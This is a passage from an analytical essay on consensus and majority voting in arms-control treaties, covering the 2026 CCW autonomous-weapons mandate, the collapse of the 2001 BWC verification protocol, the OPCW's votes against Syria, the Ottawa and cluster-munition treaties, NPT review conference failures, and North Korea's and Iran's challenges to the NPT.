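| Friday night | A plain protocol; then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions, presumed to be a protocol; then the same without the presumption |
| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

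By two in the morning, the majority had conceded the main point, and the text no longer said that the result would be a treaty. Russia reportedly still objected to the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions", and both were removed. The head of its delegation reportedly had no instructions from Moscow allowing any negotiations. Because the meetings were closed, these details rest partly on what delegates told reporters.

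Under consensus, a delegation has a strong bargaining position when it claims to lack instructions from its government. The other delegations could not check the claim before the conference ended or outvote the delegation that made it, so they could only change their own text.

The majority gave way to keep the objectors in the process. A Brazilian diplomat told Politico that countries such as Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their positions in the last hours because they feared going home with nothing. None of the accounts describes Russia or the United States threatening to withdraw from the CCW. Neither needed to, because a state that can block a text already gets most of what it could gain by threatening to leave, with far fewer drawbacks.

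#### Two readings of the result

The final document gives a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument on autonomous weapons. The parties will decide afterwards whether the instrument should be binding.

Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, and the Swiss foreign ministry called this a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of discussion. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but also described it as a glass half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators said the deal was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament could still work.

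The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, took the opposite view and regretted the failure to agree on "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate" (ICRC 2026). Stop Killer Robots called the mandate watered down, and Beatrice Fihn, the founder of Lex International, thought the conference had only put off the problem for two more years.

Earlier mandates give the optimists some support. In 2021 the parties asked the experts to "elaborate, by consensus, possible measures" (UN, 2022). In 2023 they asked for "a set of elements of an instrument", without prejudging its nature (UN, 2025). The group's chair told a preparatory meeting, in a session transcribed by the UN, that the experts had agreed on such a set on 4 September 2026. The task has therefore moved from measures to elements to an instrument, although the 2026 text still uses the 2021 verb, "elaborate".

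But states agreed to each of these steps in return for leaving the instrument's legal status open, and the new mandate leaves it open again. Any state can still block the instrument in 2028, or agree to it only as voluntary guidelines. The majority got a deadline and a slightly more definite task, but Russia and the United States can still prevent binding rules in this forum while they and others continue to develop the weapons.

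### The Biological Weapons Convention in 2001

Twenty-five years earlier, a majority that wanted stronger rules faced a single powerful objector and ended up with no text. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but has no inspectors. After it emerged that the Soviet Union had run a vast secret programme while a party to the treaty, the parties set up an Ad Hoc Group to write a protocol that would add some means of checking compliance. The group began work in 1995.

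By spring 2001 the group's chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had produced a compromise draft of about 200 pages. It would have required states to declare their biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and certain production plants. A new international organisation would have visited randomly chosen declared sites and investigated suspected violations.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States could not support the draft and that no amount of editing would change this. His two main objections were that the protocol would not catch cheats and that it would expose the secrets of American drug companies and biodefence laboratories. He argued that cheats would escape because the equipment that makes vaccines can also make weapons, and a violator could remove the evidence before a visit.

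The first objection had some merit. Biological work leaves few of the large, distinctive traces that nuclear work does, and several specialists who supported the protocol accepted that it could not detect every violation, but argued that declarations and visits would still make cheating riskier and provide a lawful way to investigate suspicions. Other governments found the second objection harder to accept, since Britain, Germany and Switzerland also had large drug industries and were willing to sign. In September the *New York Times* revealed secret American biodefence projects, including one to build a small germ factory from commercially available parts. The report made some of these governments wonder what the United States wanted to protect.

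No rule prevented the other states from finishing the protocol among themselves, but they chose not to because they saw little value in a verification system without the country with the largest biotechnology industry. The American refusal therefore had more effect than a formal veto would have. The group dispersed in August without agreeing on even a report of its work.

#### The last afternoon

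The Fifth Review Conference opened in Geneva on 19 November 2001, weeks after letters containing anthrax had killed several people in the United States. In the opening debate, John Bolton, then an American under-secretary of state, accused Iraq and North Korea of violating the convention and named several other states as suspects. The United States argued that the treaty's problem was these violators, and that inspecting honest states would not help.

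Delegates had nonetheless agreed on most of a final declaration when, in the closing hours of the last day, 7 December, the United States proposed new wording that would have replaced the Ad Hoc Group and its mandate with annual meetings. Many other parties, including close American allies, regarded the mandate as the one thing they could not give up. Tóth, who was also presiding over the conference, saw no chance of agreement and got the delegates to adjourn for a year.

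Under the consensus rule, the United States could block the protocol, but it could not abolish the group that had been writing it, because that also needed everyone's consent. Each side preferred no text to the other's text, which is the condition for deadlock in the nine-party example.

A voting rule has little effect if the majority needs the minority's cooperation more than it needs a decision. The rules of procedure allowed a two-thirds vote once all efforts to reach consensus had failed. The parties had never used this power and did not use it then. They could have outvoted the United States on the wording of a declaration, but a vote would not have made it accept inspections.

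When the conference resumed in November 2002, Tóth offered a short plan and made clear that he would not reopen it. The parties would meet every year until 2005 to discuss five subjects, including national laws, the security of dangerous pathogens and the investigation of suspicious outbreaks, but they would not negotiate anything binding. The United States had wanted even less, while the others had wanted much more. They adopted this weak text within days, a year after the deadlock of 2001.

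#### Verification since then

The parties never formally ended the Ad Hoc Group's mandate, but the group has not met again. The 2006 review conference gave the convention a support unit with a staff of three, while the organisation that carries out the chemical weapons ban employs several hundred people.

The Biological Weapons Convention has no agreed way to investigate accusations. In 2022 Russia accused the United States of running military biological laboratories in Ukraine. It called a special meeting of the parties, which reached no conclusion, and then asked the UN Security Council for an inquiry. Only Russia and China voted in favour. The United States, Britain and France voted against, and ten members abstained. Most governments did not believe the accusation, but the convention had no inspectors who could have dismissed it with authority.

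At the end of 2022 the parties set up a working group on strengthening the convention, and put compliance and verification back on the agenda for the first time since 2001. They hoped the group would finish by the end of 2025. It also works by consensus, and a package of first steps failed in December 2024 because not all members could accept it.

In September 2025 President Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States would lead an effort to enforce the convention, using an AI system to verify compliance. This was a marked change of tone, since the United States had rejected the protocol. He did not explain how the system would get its data without declarations and access to sites, and the convention still has no inspectorate.

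The majority in 2001 avoided a breach with the United States, and no party left over the dispute. But it gave up about a quarter of a century in which an inspectorate might have gained experience, while biotechnology became much cheaper and more widespread.

### Voting to punish Syria

The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, has 193 parties and its own inspectorate, and its parties can take decisions without unanimity. They meet each year as a Conference, which tries to reach consensus on matters of substance. If it cannot, the chair waits 24 hours and then calls a vote, in which a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of the members present and voting, not counting abstentions. In the 41-member Executive Council, which handles business between conferences, a proposal needs the support of two-thirds of all members, so an abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

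Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents and precursors, which other countries helped to remove and destroy, but attacks with chlorine and sarin continued.

For two years, a joint body of the UN and the Chemical Weapons Convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), investigated who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for several of them. In late 2017 Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed the renewal of the body's mandate in the Security Council. OPCW inspectors could still establish that someone had used a chemical weapon, but not who.

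Britain and other governments called a special session of the Conference for June 2018, where a veto was not available. They proposed that the OPCW itself should identify those responsible for attacks in Syria. The proposal passed by 82 votes to 24. Later decisions followed the same route:

| Date | Body | Decision | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | Conference | OPCW to identify who carried out chemical attacks in Syria | 82 | 24 |
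| July 2020 | Executive Council | Syria to declare its remaining weapons and facilities within 90 days | 29 | 3 |
| April 2021 | Conference | Suspend some of Syria's rights as a member | 87 | 15 |
| November 2023 | Conference | Recommend controls on exports that could help Syria make chemical weapons | 69 | 10 |

The new investigators reported in April 2020 that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine against the town of Ltamenah in March 2017. The Executive Council set a deadline in July, and Syria did not meet it. In April 2021 the Conference took away Syria's rights to vote, to stand for election to the Council and to hold any office in the organisation. The parties had never before used this power, which Article XII of the convention gives them against a member that fails to correct a violation.

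#### What made the votes possible

The rule on abstentions probably decided the outcome in 2021. Eighty-seven states voted in favour, 15 voted against and 34 abstained. The supporters had 85 per cent of the votes cast but only 64 per cent of the states taking part. If abstentions had counted, as they do in the Executive Council, the motion would have fallen short of two-thirds.

Many governments did not want to defend chemical attacks or offend Russia, and they could avoid both by abstaining because abstentions did not count. If a treaty counted abstentions against a penalty, those governments would have to vote for it, which is much harder to arrange. Abstentions do count this way in the Executive Council, where the 2020 decision needed 28 votes and got 29.

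It also helped that the question was narrow. The supporters did not ask other states to impose trade sanctions or accept any risk. Suspending a state's vote in The Hague puts almost no burden on the enforcing states, so the supporters had little difficulty finding enough participants, a problem that can ruin a more demanding penalty.

#### Russia's objections

Russia argued that only the Security Council may decide who is responsible for such attacks, and that the 2018 decision gave the OPCW a power its members had never agreed to. In Russia's view, the decision changed the convention without following the amendment procedure. A substantive amendment fails if even one party votes against it, so this reading would have given Russia a veto.

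The supporters replied that they were using powers the convention already contained. The convention requires the Conference to oversee how members carry out the treaty and to take the measures needed to ensure compliance, and a body that can punish a violator must presumably be able to identify one. But the convention does not explicitly mention attribution, so each side had an argument. The vote settled the matter in practice but did not persuade Russia.

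Disputes of this kind are likely wherever a treaty lets a majority make decisions but requires unanimity for amendments. The majority has reason to call a new power a decision, while the minority has reason to call it an amendment, which it can block. Drafters can avoid some of these disputes by listing in the treaty what the majority may do about a violation.

The outvoted states then opposed the OPCW's budget because it paid for the new investigators, but it passed in November 2018 by 99 votes to 27. That month's review conference ended without an agreed final document, largely because of the dispute over attribution, and so did the next one in 2023. The CWC's parties could have voted on those texts too, but they had always adopted them by consensus, and adopting one over the objections of Russia and its supporters would have defeated the purpose of showing unity.

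The majority got its investigators and its penalty but lost two final documents. This helped enforcement overall, because a review document has little effect on an accused state's behavior, and an official finding of responsibility has more. However, ordinary business became more hostile, and in November 2023 Russia failed to win re-election to the Executive Council.

#### No exodus, and not much compliance

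No state withdrew from the convention over these votes. A Russian official compared the OPCW to the Titanic after the 2018 decision, but Russia, Syria and Iran all stayed. This runs counter to Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild's finding that organisations with binding majority votes lose more members. But it fits their more detailed result that the effect is strongest among democracies, since most of the votes' strongest opponents were autocracies.

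Leaving would also have had drawbacks for them. The convention bans members from trading certain chemicals with non-members and restricts trade in others, which matters to any country with a chemical industry. A departing state would have lost access to inspectors' reports and debates, and its exit would have looked like an admission of guilt.

But the penalty did not make Syria comply. The government of Bashar al-Assad continued to deny the attacks and never gave a complete declaration. Cooperation improved only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. The OPCW's director-general visited Damascus in February 2025, and the following month the new foreign minister promised the Executive Council that Syria would destroy whatever remained of the programme. The OPCW estimated that more than 100 sites might need checking. Under the 2021 decision, the return of Syria's rights depends on the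 director-general reporting that Syria has completed its declarations and resolved the outstanding questions.

The years of investigation were useful, because the inspectors had kept a list of unanswered questions that the new government could help them work through. But a war, rather than the suspension, changed Syria's policy.

Syria was also easy to outvote because it was poor, already under sanctions and in the middle of a civil war, and its departure would have harmed the other members less than that of almost any major power. In May 2024, the United States accused Russia of using the choking agent chloropicrin against Ukrainian troops, which the convention forbids, but by the end of 2025 the parties had not voted to suspend Russia's rights. The evidence was at an earlier stage than in Syria's case, but the difference also fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's data, in which members rarely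 suspend states whose cooperation they need. A two-thirds rule allows the majority to punish a minority but doesn't make it willing to punish a powerful one.

### Making the treaty elsewhere

If a forum's rules don't let a majority adopt a text by vote, and the majority will not accept a weak one, it can write a treaty elsewhere without the objectors. The states that do this usually remain members of the old agreement. This has happened twice in the CCW.

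In May 1996 the CCW's parties finished revising their rules on landmines. The new protocol restricted anti-personnel mines without banning them, because major military powers would not agree to a ban. That October, at a conference in Ottawa, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised the other delegates by inviting them to return by the end of 1997 to sign a treaty banning the mines. Only governments that accepted the goal of a ban took full part in the talks that followed.

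Negotiators of the Mine Ban Treaty met in Oslo in September 1997 under rules that allowed decisions by a two-thirds vote. The United States asked for changes, including an exception for Korea and a delay of several years before the main duties applied. Consensus rules would have let it block a text without those changes, but in Oslo it could not find enough support, so it gave up and stayed out of the treaty. In December, 122 states signed it.

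Negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, followed the same course. The CCW's review conference in November 2006 failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty about them, and Norway immediately announced it would hold its own talks. In Dublin in May 2008, 107 states adopted the Convention on Cluster Munitions, and 94 signed it that December.

In 2011 the United States, Russia, China and other large owners of cluster munitions supported a weaker CCW protocol that would have prohibited only munitions made before 1980. About fifty states objected that it would legitimise weapons they had just banned. These states had earlier negotiated outside the CCW to escape a veto, but now used the forum's consensus rule to block the protocol.

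A move can also be much shorter. In March 2013, Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty at a UN conference that required consensus. Five days later, its supporters took the same text to the General Assembly, which adopted it by 154 votes to 3, with 23 abstentions. The Assembly could open the treaty for signature but could not bind states that declined to sign. This route worked because almost every government had already accepted the text, so supporters only had to bypass three.

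#### What the new treaties gained and lost

The new forums produced far stronger rules than the CCW could. Members of the Mine Ban Treaty have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. The legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost disappeared, and for some years several non-members reduced their use of mines or stopped exporting them. A treaty can therefore influence states outside it by making a weapon disreputable.

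That influence has limits when a war begins. The United States, Russia, China, India and Pakistan joined neither treaty, and they hold most of the remaining landmines. Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions since 2022, and the United States began sending Ukraine large quantities in 2023. The members that later withdrew from the Mine Ban Treaty border one of these non-members. The majority avoided the objectors' veto by moving to another forum, but the resulting treaties do not legally bind the objectors.

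Even in the breakaway talks, negotiators weakened the treaty somewhat to attract members. The cluster munitions treaty exempts certain weapons with fewer than ten submunitions, each able to find a single target, and it lets members join military operations with states that still use the banned kinds. Without these terms, several American allies would probably have stayed out. But the organisers could decide how much to concede and to whom, whereas a consensus forum has to satisfy its most reluctant member.

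The exchange can be written as a rough comparison. If a weak treaty with strength *w* covers everyone, and a strong one with strength *s* covers a share *m* of the dangerous activity, the strong treaty does more good when

*s* × *m* > *w*

If a weak text has a strength of 2 and a strong one has a strength of 8, the strong treaty is better when its members account for more than a quarter of the activity. Activity means the weapons or their use, so one state with millions of landmines counts for more than a hundred states with few.

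This approach treats each member's restraint as valuable whatever the others do. That is reasonable for landmines, because each field an army leaves unmined is safer for the people who live there. It is less reasonable for a weapon that gives its owner an advantage over those without it. Each rival that stays outside a treaty banning such a weapon may leave the members worse off, and some states will not join.

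Autonomous weapons fall in between. A ban on machines that find and attack people without human control would protect civilians wherever its members fought, even if Russia and the United States stayed out. But armies expect autonomy to matter more each year, and a state whose neighbour had such weapons would find it hard to do without them.

There is political support for a move outside the CCW. On 29 October 2026, 163 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, far more than the CCW has members. Grete Herlofson, the head of the Norwegian Red Cross, urged Norway and others to prepare a process outside the CCW, modelled on the landmine and cluster munitions treaties. Løvold concluded after the conference that states serious about legal rules would have to look elsewhere. But voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than a ban does, so fewer countries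 would support a text with real prohibitions.

The CCW's new mandate makes it harder for governments that want a treaty to pursue one elsewhere. While the experts are drafting an instrument, hesitant governments can say that a rival process would be premature, and supporters may have to wait until 2028 to prove them wrong. In 1996 and 2006, supporters turned to a separate process within months of a clear disappointment, but the 2026 compromise gave them just enough progress to be a reason to stay.

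## The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty after failed conferences and a withdrawal

Seven of the Non-Proliferation Treaty's eleven review conferences have ended without a substantive final document. North Korea has announced its withdrawal, and Iranian politicians keep threatening to pull Iran out. The failed conferences, the threats and the withdrawal have had very different effects on the treaty.

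Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and to accept safeguards, which let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) account for their nuclear material. In return, they can get help with civilian nuclear technology. The five states that tested a weapon before 1967 (the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China) promise to pursue disarmament. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined.

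### The failures of 2015, 2022 and 2026

Each of the last three review conferences broke down over a regional dispute (Arms Control Association, *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*, 2026).

| Conference | Disputed text | Who refused it |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | A plan for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction | The United States, joined by Britain and Canada |
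| 2022 | References to Russia's occupation of the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine | Russia |
| 2026 | A statement that Iran "can never seek, develop or acquire any nuclear weapons" | Iran, while the United States refused to drop it |

The 2015 dispute was over a promised meeting on ridding the Middle East of nuclear weapons. Arab states had accepted the treaty's indefinite extension in 1995 alongside a resolution calling for a Middle East free of these weapons, and the 2010 conference had promised a regional meeting in 2012 that never took place. The 2015 draft set a deadline of March 2016 for the meeting and would have let the UN Secretary-General call it even if some states in the region had not agreed to its terms. The United States objected to both provisions, largely because Israel, which is not a party to the treaty, could have faced a conference it had not accepted.

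In 2022 Russia used the consensus rule to block a draft final document that criticised its conduct. Russian troops had seized the Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant in March of that year, and the draft expressed concern about military activity around Ukrainian nuclear plants and Ukraine's loss of control over them. Russia blocked it even though the draft did not accuse it of seeking nuclear weapons, which it may lawfully possess.

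These public clashes may have spared other governments from having to voice their own objections. Elbahtimy writes in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock* that the clashes in 2015 and 2022 hid widespread disappointment with weak drafts.

### How the 2026 conference ended

The 2026 conference came closest to an enforcement dispute, because many parties wanted it to address one member's violation. It opened in New York on 27 April, two months after the United States and Israel went to war with Iran for the second time in a year. On the first day, the United States objected at length when the Non-Aligned Movement, a large group of mostly developing countries, nominated Iran as one of 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents.

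Western governments and many others wanted the final document to express concern that the IAEA's board had found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran and some other states answered that two nuclear-armed countries had bombed facilities under international inspection. An earlier draft had condemned those attacks, but the final draft did not.

Diplomats told the Arms Control Association that the American delegation insisted on keeping the language about Iran in paragraph 15. Iran rejected that language and objected to the missing condemnation. As in the 2001 biological weapons talks, each side preferred having no text to accepting the other's.

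Iran behaved differently in 2010, when it was already under UN sanctions. That year's final document called on states to respect their safeguards obligations, a clear reference to Iran, and Iran let it pass. George Perkovich, an analyst quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2010), pointed out that Iran could have blocked it. Unlike the 2026 draft, the 2010 text did not single Iran out for criticism, which probably helped. But nobody had yet bombed Iran's enrichment plants in 2010, so the change in wording cannot by itself explain the change in Iran's behaviour.

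On 22 May the conference president, the Vietnamese ambassador Do Hung Viet, announced that there was no consensus and did not submit the draft for adoption. He told reporters that no state had blocked the draft, since he had never submitted it, and that he wanted to remain neutral. *Looking Beyond the NPT Review Conference* (Wan 2026) contrasts this with 2015 and 2022, when the presidents submitted their drafts.

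Viet's decision in 2026 avoided a public confrontation, but it also spared Iran and the United States some of the embarrassment of being seen to wreck the conference, because neither had to refuse the text formally. The rules of procedure allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance after a 48-hour delay, but the parties have never adopted a final document that way, and by the last afternoon it was too late to try.

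Removing paragraph 15 might not have saved the document. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) identifies Iran as the main cause of the failure but suggests that something else might have caused it otherwise. Russia wanted to delete text on North Korea's weapons that Australia, Canada, Japan and South Korea wanted to keep. Another passage, on stationing nuclear weapons with allies and promises to defend those allies, was cut to a bland acknowledgement by the third revision and removed in the fourth (Sethi and Samudra, 2026). Wan also thinks the focus on Iran conceals the draft's other shortcomings.

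Viet then asked for a smaller agreement, on improving the review process itself. Russia, China and Iran blocked that as well.

### A disaster or no tragedy

Viet called a third failure in a row "disastrous for this regime". He had warned before the conference that the treaty might lose its credibility. But Andrei Belousov, the head of the Russian delegation, said in RIA Novosti's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026) that Russia did not regard the result as a tragedy, since the treaty remained in force and all its parties had reaffirmed their commitment and agreed to begin another review cycle.

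Belousov had an interest in playing down the damage, because Russia had refused the 2022 text and helped block the procedural agreement in 2026. But the membership figures support him so far. No party has given notice of withdrawal since the 2015 failure, and earlier failures did not lead to mass withdrawals either. France and China both joined in 1992, after the 1990 conference ended without a final document.

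Inspections also continued, because the IAEA's authority comes from its safeguards agreements with individual states. The agency did lose access to Iran's most important nuclear sites, but this was because of a war, eleven months before the 2026 conference failed.

The kind of damage Viet had in mind would not show up in membership figures. Governments could remain in the treaty but become less willing to accept tougher inspections, pay for enforcement or believe the nuclear powers' promises to disarm. In *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT*, Kimball (2026) concludes that states still support the treaty strongly in their speeches but do much less to carry it out. The draft they failed to adopt was modest and would mainly have reaffirmed the treaty and the decisions of 1995, 2000 and 2010. Kingston Reif of the research organisation RAND, writing in War on the Rocks, thinks nobody can take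 the treaty's long-term health for granted.

If that kind of decline is under way, a failed conference could be more a symptom of it than a cause. The dispute over paragraph 15 did not create the hostility between the United States and Iran, and adopting the document would not have returned inspectors to Iran's enrichment plants.

### North Korea's notice, return and exit

North Korea's departure grew out of a dispute with inspectors. It joined the treaty in 1985 but did not bring a safeguards agreement into force until 1992, years after the deadline. It then declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in 1990, and had produced less than 100 grams. The IAEA's laboratory analysis indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium several times, so it might have been hiding enough for a bomb.

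In February 1993 Hans Blix, the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, asked for a special inspection, the procedure for visiting places that a state has not declared, of two sites at Yongbyon, North Korea's main nuclear complex. American satellite photographs suggested that North Korea had hidden nuclear waste there, and samples of the waste could have shown how much plutonium it had made. North Korea refused, saying that the sites were military.

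On 25 February the IAEA's board demanded that North Korea grant access within a month. On 12 March North Korea gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, citing joint military exercises by the United States and South Korea and accusing the agency of bias. The board found North Korea in non-compliance on 1 April and reported it to the UN Security Council. In May the Council, with China abstaining, asked North Korea to reconsider but imposed no sanctions.

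The treaty requires three months' notice, so the withdrawal was due to take effect on 12 June. The United States opened direct talks and offered assurances that it would not threaten or use force. On 11 June, North Korea announced that it was suspending its withdrawal for as long as it considered necessary.

North Korea still did not admit inspectors to the two sites. It claimed a special status under which it would decide what they could see, and in the spring of 1994 it unloaded fuel from its reactor in a way that destroyed much of the evidence about past plutonium production. The United States began seeking sanctions and studied plans to bomb Yongbyon. The crisis eased in June after former president Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang and came back with an offer to freeze the programme.

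The resulting deal, the Agreed Framework of October 1994, contained large concessions by both sides:

| North Korea | The United States and its partners |
|---|---|
| Freeze its reactor and the plant for separating plutonium | Supply 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year |
| Stop building two larger reactors | Build two reactors of a type less suited to making bombs |
| Let inspectors monitor the freeze | Move towards normal political and economic relations |
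| Stay in the treaty and eventually accept full inspections | Give formal assurances against the use of nuclear weapons |

The agreement put off the disputed inspections until much of the first new reactor was complete, so North Korea kept any plutonium it had hidden. It also received fuel in exchange for not making more.

In October 2002 American officials accused North Korea of secretly working on uranium enrichment, the other main route to a bomb. The United States and its partners halted the oil shipments after November. In December North Korea broke the seals at Yongbyon, removed the cameras and expelled the inspectors. On 10 January 2003 it announced that its withdrawal would take effect the next day, arguing that it had already served all but one day of its notice period in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006.

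### Is North Korea still a party?

The other parties have never agreed on whether or when North Korea left the treaty. One view is that it paused its notice of withdrawal in 1993 and resumed it ten years later, so it left on 11 January 2003. But neither the treaty nor the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which lets a state revoke its notice, mentions pausing one. A second view is that the 1993 "suspension" revoked the notice, so North Korea had to give a new three months' notice and left in April 2003 at the earliest. A third view is that it never validly left, either because a state should not be able to escape a violation by withdrawing or because the events it cited did not meet the treaty's test for withdrawal.

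At a preparatory meeting in 2003, the chair avoided ruling on North Korea's status by keeping its nameplate himself. In 2006 the Security Council demanded that North Korea retract its announcement of withdrawal, but that demand also left its status open. As a result, the number of parties is uncertain. PassBlue's *Will the NPT Review End Successfully* (2026) gives 191, while Wan gives 190.

This vagueness let governments negotiate with North Korea without first declaring it either in violation of the treaty or no longer bound by it, and it spared the parties a quarrel that could have taken up another conference. But the parties also passed up the chance to establish what happens when a state breaks the treaty, gives notice and leaves, so there is no collective decision to deter a government considering the same course today.

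### Did pressure drive North Korea out?

The order of events suggests that enforcement pressure led North Korea to leave the treaty. It gave notice of withdrawal within weeks of the IAEA board's demand for a special inspection, reversed itself when the United States offered talks, and left for good after the oil shipments stopped. It had been in the treaty for seven years before anyone pressed for a special inspection.

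But North Korea had been hiding plutonium from the inspectors before they applied any pressure. It also began acquiring enrichment technology from a Pakistani network in the 1990s, while it was receiving fuel oil. A government that wanted only security guarantees and electricity would have had little reason to take that risk.

North Korean leaders may have kept a second route to the bomb because they doubted that the Americans would deliver. The reactors promised in 1994 were years behind schedule, many members of the US Congress disliked the agreement, and the two countries never normalized relations. Nobody knows whether North Korea would have given up that second route if the other side had kept its promises fully and on time.

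The evidence best fits the view that North Korea wanted at least the option of a bomb all along, and that its confrontations with the enforcing states determined when it left the treaty. The 1994 deal did not remove that ambition, but it stopped plutonium production at Yongbyon for eight years, and North Korea never finished two larger reactors that could have made enough plutonium for dozens of weapons. Accommodation therefore achieved more than its critics claim, although it required the other parties to tolerate an unresolved violation.

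Without the 1993 demand, the agency would have had to accept a declaration that its own samples contradicted, and every other member would have learned that they could get away with a false declaration. The enforcing states therefore had good reason to stand firm, but they had not agreed on a penalty by the time North Korea refused. China did not want sanctions, and the available military options risked a war in which North Korean artillery could have devastated Seoul.

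### Why nobody followed

South Korea and Japan were the most likely to leave the treaty next, since a North Korean bomb threatened them most and both had advanced nuclear industries. They stayed because the United States had promised to defend them, with nuclear weapons if necessary. Both also relied on imported nuclear fuel, which suppliers would have cut off if either country had started building weapons.

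North Korea had no group of friendly states that shared its grievance, and its isolation and poverty made it an unattractive example to follow. Its withdrawal was also less of a shock because its neighbours had suspected for a decade that it had enough plutonium for one or two bombs. The announcement therefore changed its legal position more than the danger to them.

Cuba joined the treaty in November 2002, two months before North Korea left, and Libya agreed to give up its secret weapons programme in December 2003. In the threshold model, North Korea's departure alone was not enough to reach any other state's threshold for leaving.

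That could still change, because South Korea's restraint depends largely on the American guarantee. Polls in recent years have found that most South Koreans want their country to have its own nuclear weapons. If they lost confidence in American protection, North Korea's 2003 withdrawal could help cause another one decades later.

### Iran after June 2025

Iran has not left the treaty, but inspectors know less about its most sensitive nuclear material than they did when Iran was only under suspicion. The current dispute began on 12 June 2025, when the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. The main complaint was that Iran had failed for years to explain uranium traces at undeclared sites.

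Israel attacked Iran's nuclear facilities the next day, according to Geo News' *IAEA escalates Iran nuclear dispute with first Security Council referral* (2026), and the United States joined in later that month. The vote cannot have been the whole reason for the attack, because an operation of that size takes months to prepare. But Iranians could easily see the vote and the attack as parts of one campaign, and their government blamed the agency for not condemning the strikes. Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors under a law that parliament passed in late June.

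Britain, France and Germany then used a procedure set up with the 2015 nuclear deal to restore the UN sanctions that the deal had lifted. The sanctions would return automatically after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China could not block them with a veto. They took effect in September 2025. That month, Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections, but Iran cancelled the agreement in November after the agency's board passed another resolution criticizing Iran.

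War broke out again on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites were among the targets once more. On 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the fighting. Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported within a week that the agency expected to go back. But the 60 days allowed for a final agreement ran out on 17 August without one, and the bombed sites stayed closed.

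On 9 September the board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council. Russia, China and Niger voted against. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), a June 2026 finding of non-compliance was based on the refusal of access, and the Council is unlikely to act because Russia and China can veto any new measure.

The enforcing states have few penalties left to threaten Iran with. The UN sanctions are already back, and the United States and Israel have twice used force. A further resolution can record that Iran is in breach, but it adds little to the penalties Iran already suffers.

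Iran denies any violation. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, said that the attacks had made safe access "materially impossible". Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesman who blamed the alleged non-compliance on the attacks. President Masoud Pezeshkian said later in September that Iran would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement, which suggests that Iran is withholding access more to get a deal than because access is impossible.

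There had been no progress by late November. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" and cited the agency's repeated assurance that no technical obstacle prevented a visit. The only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant. Iran has not told the agency what happened to its highly enriched uranium, some of it close to weapons grade.

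### What Iran's threats to leave are worth

Iranian politicians have threatened many times to leave the treaty. In January 2020 the foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, said that Iran would quit if European governments sent its case to the Security Council. Since then, the sanctions have returned, the board has reported Iran to the Council, and two wars have damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. As of early December 2026, Iran was still a party and had not given notice of withdrawal.

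Iran's threats to leave the treaty have become more organised, however. On 19 September Mohsen Rezaei, secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said Iran had not decided whether to withdraw and its decision would depend on American behaviour, according to Xinhua's *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior* (2026). The next day a member of parliament, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, submitted an urgent proposal to leave. By 23 November the head of parliament's national security committee had several withdrawal bills ready and was waiting for the leadership to decide, according to *Иран подготовил несколько законопроектов о выходе из ДНЯО, заявил депутат* (2026) from the Russian state agency RIA Novosti.

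The Egyptian news site Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) quotes another member of that committee, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, as saying that, on instructions from above, Iran would not leave the treaty, and that it should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon. He warned that even discussing withdrawal in parliament could further harm the country.

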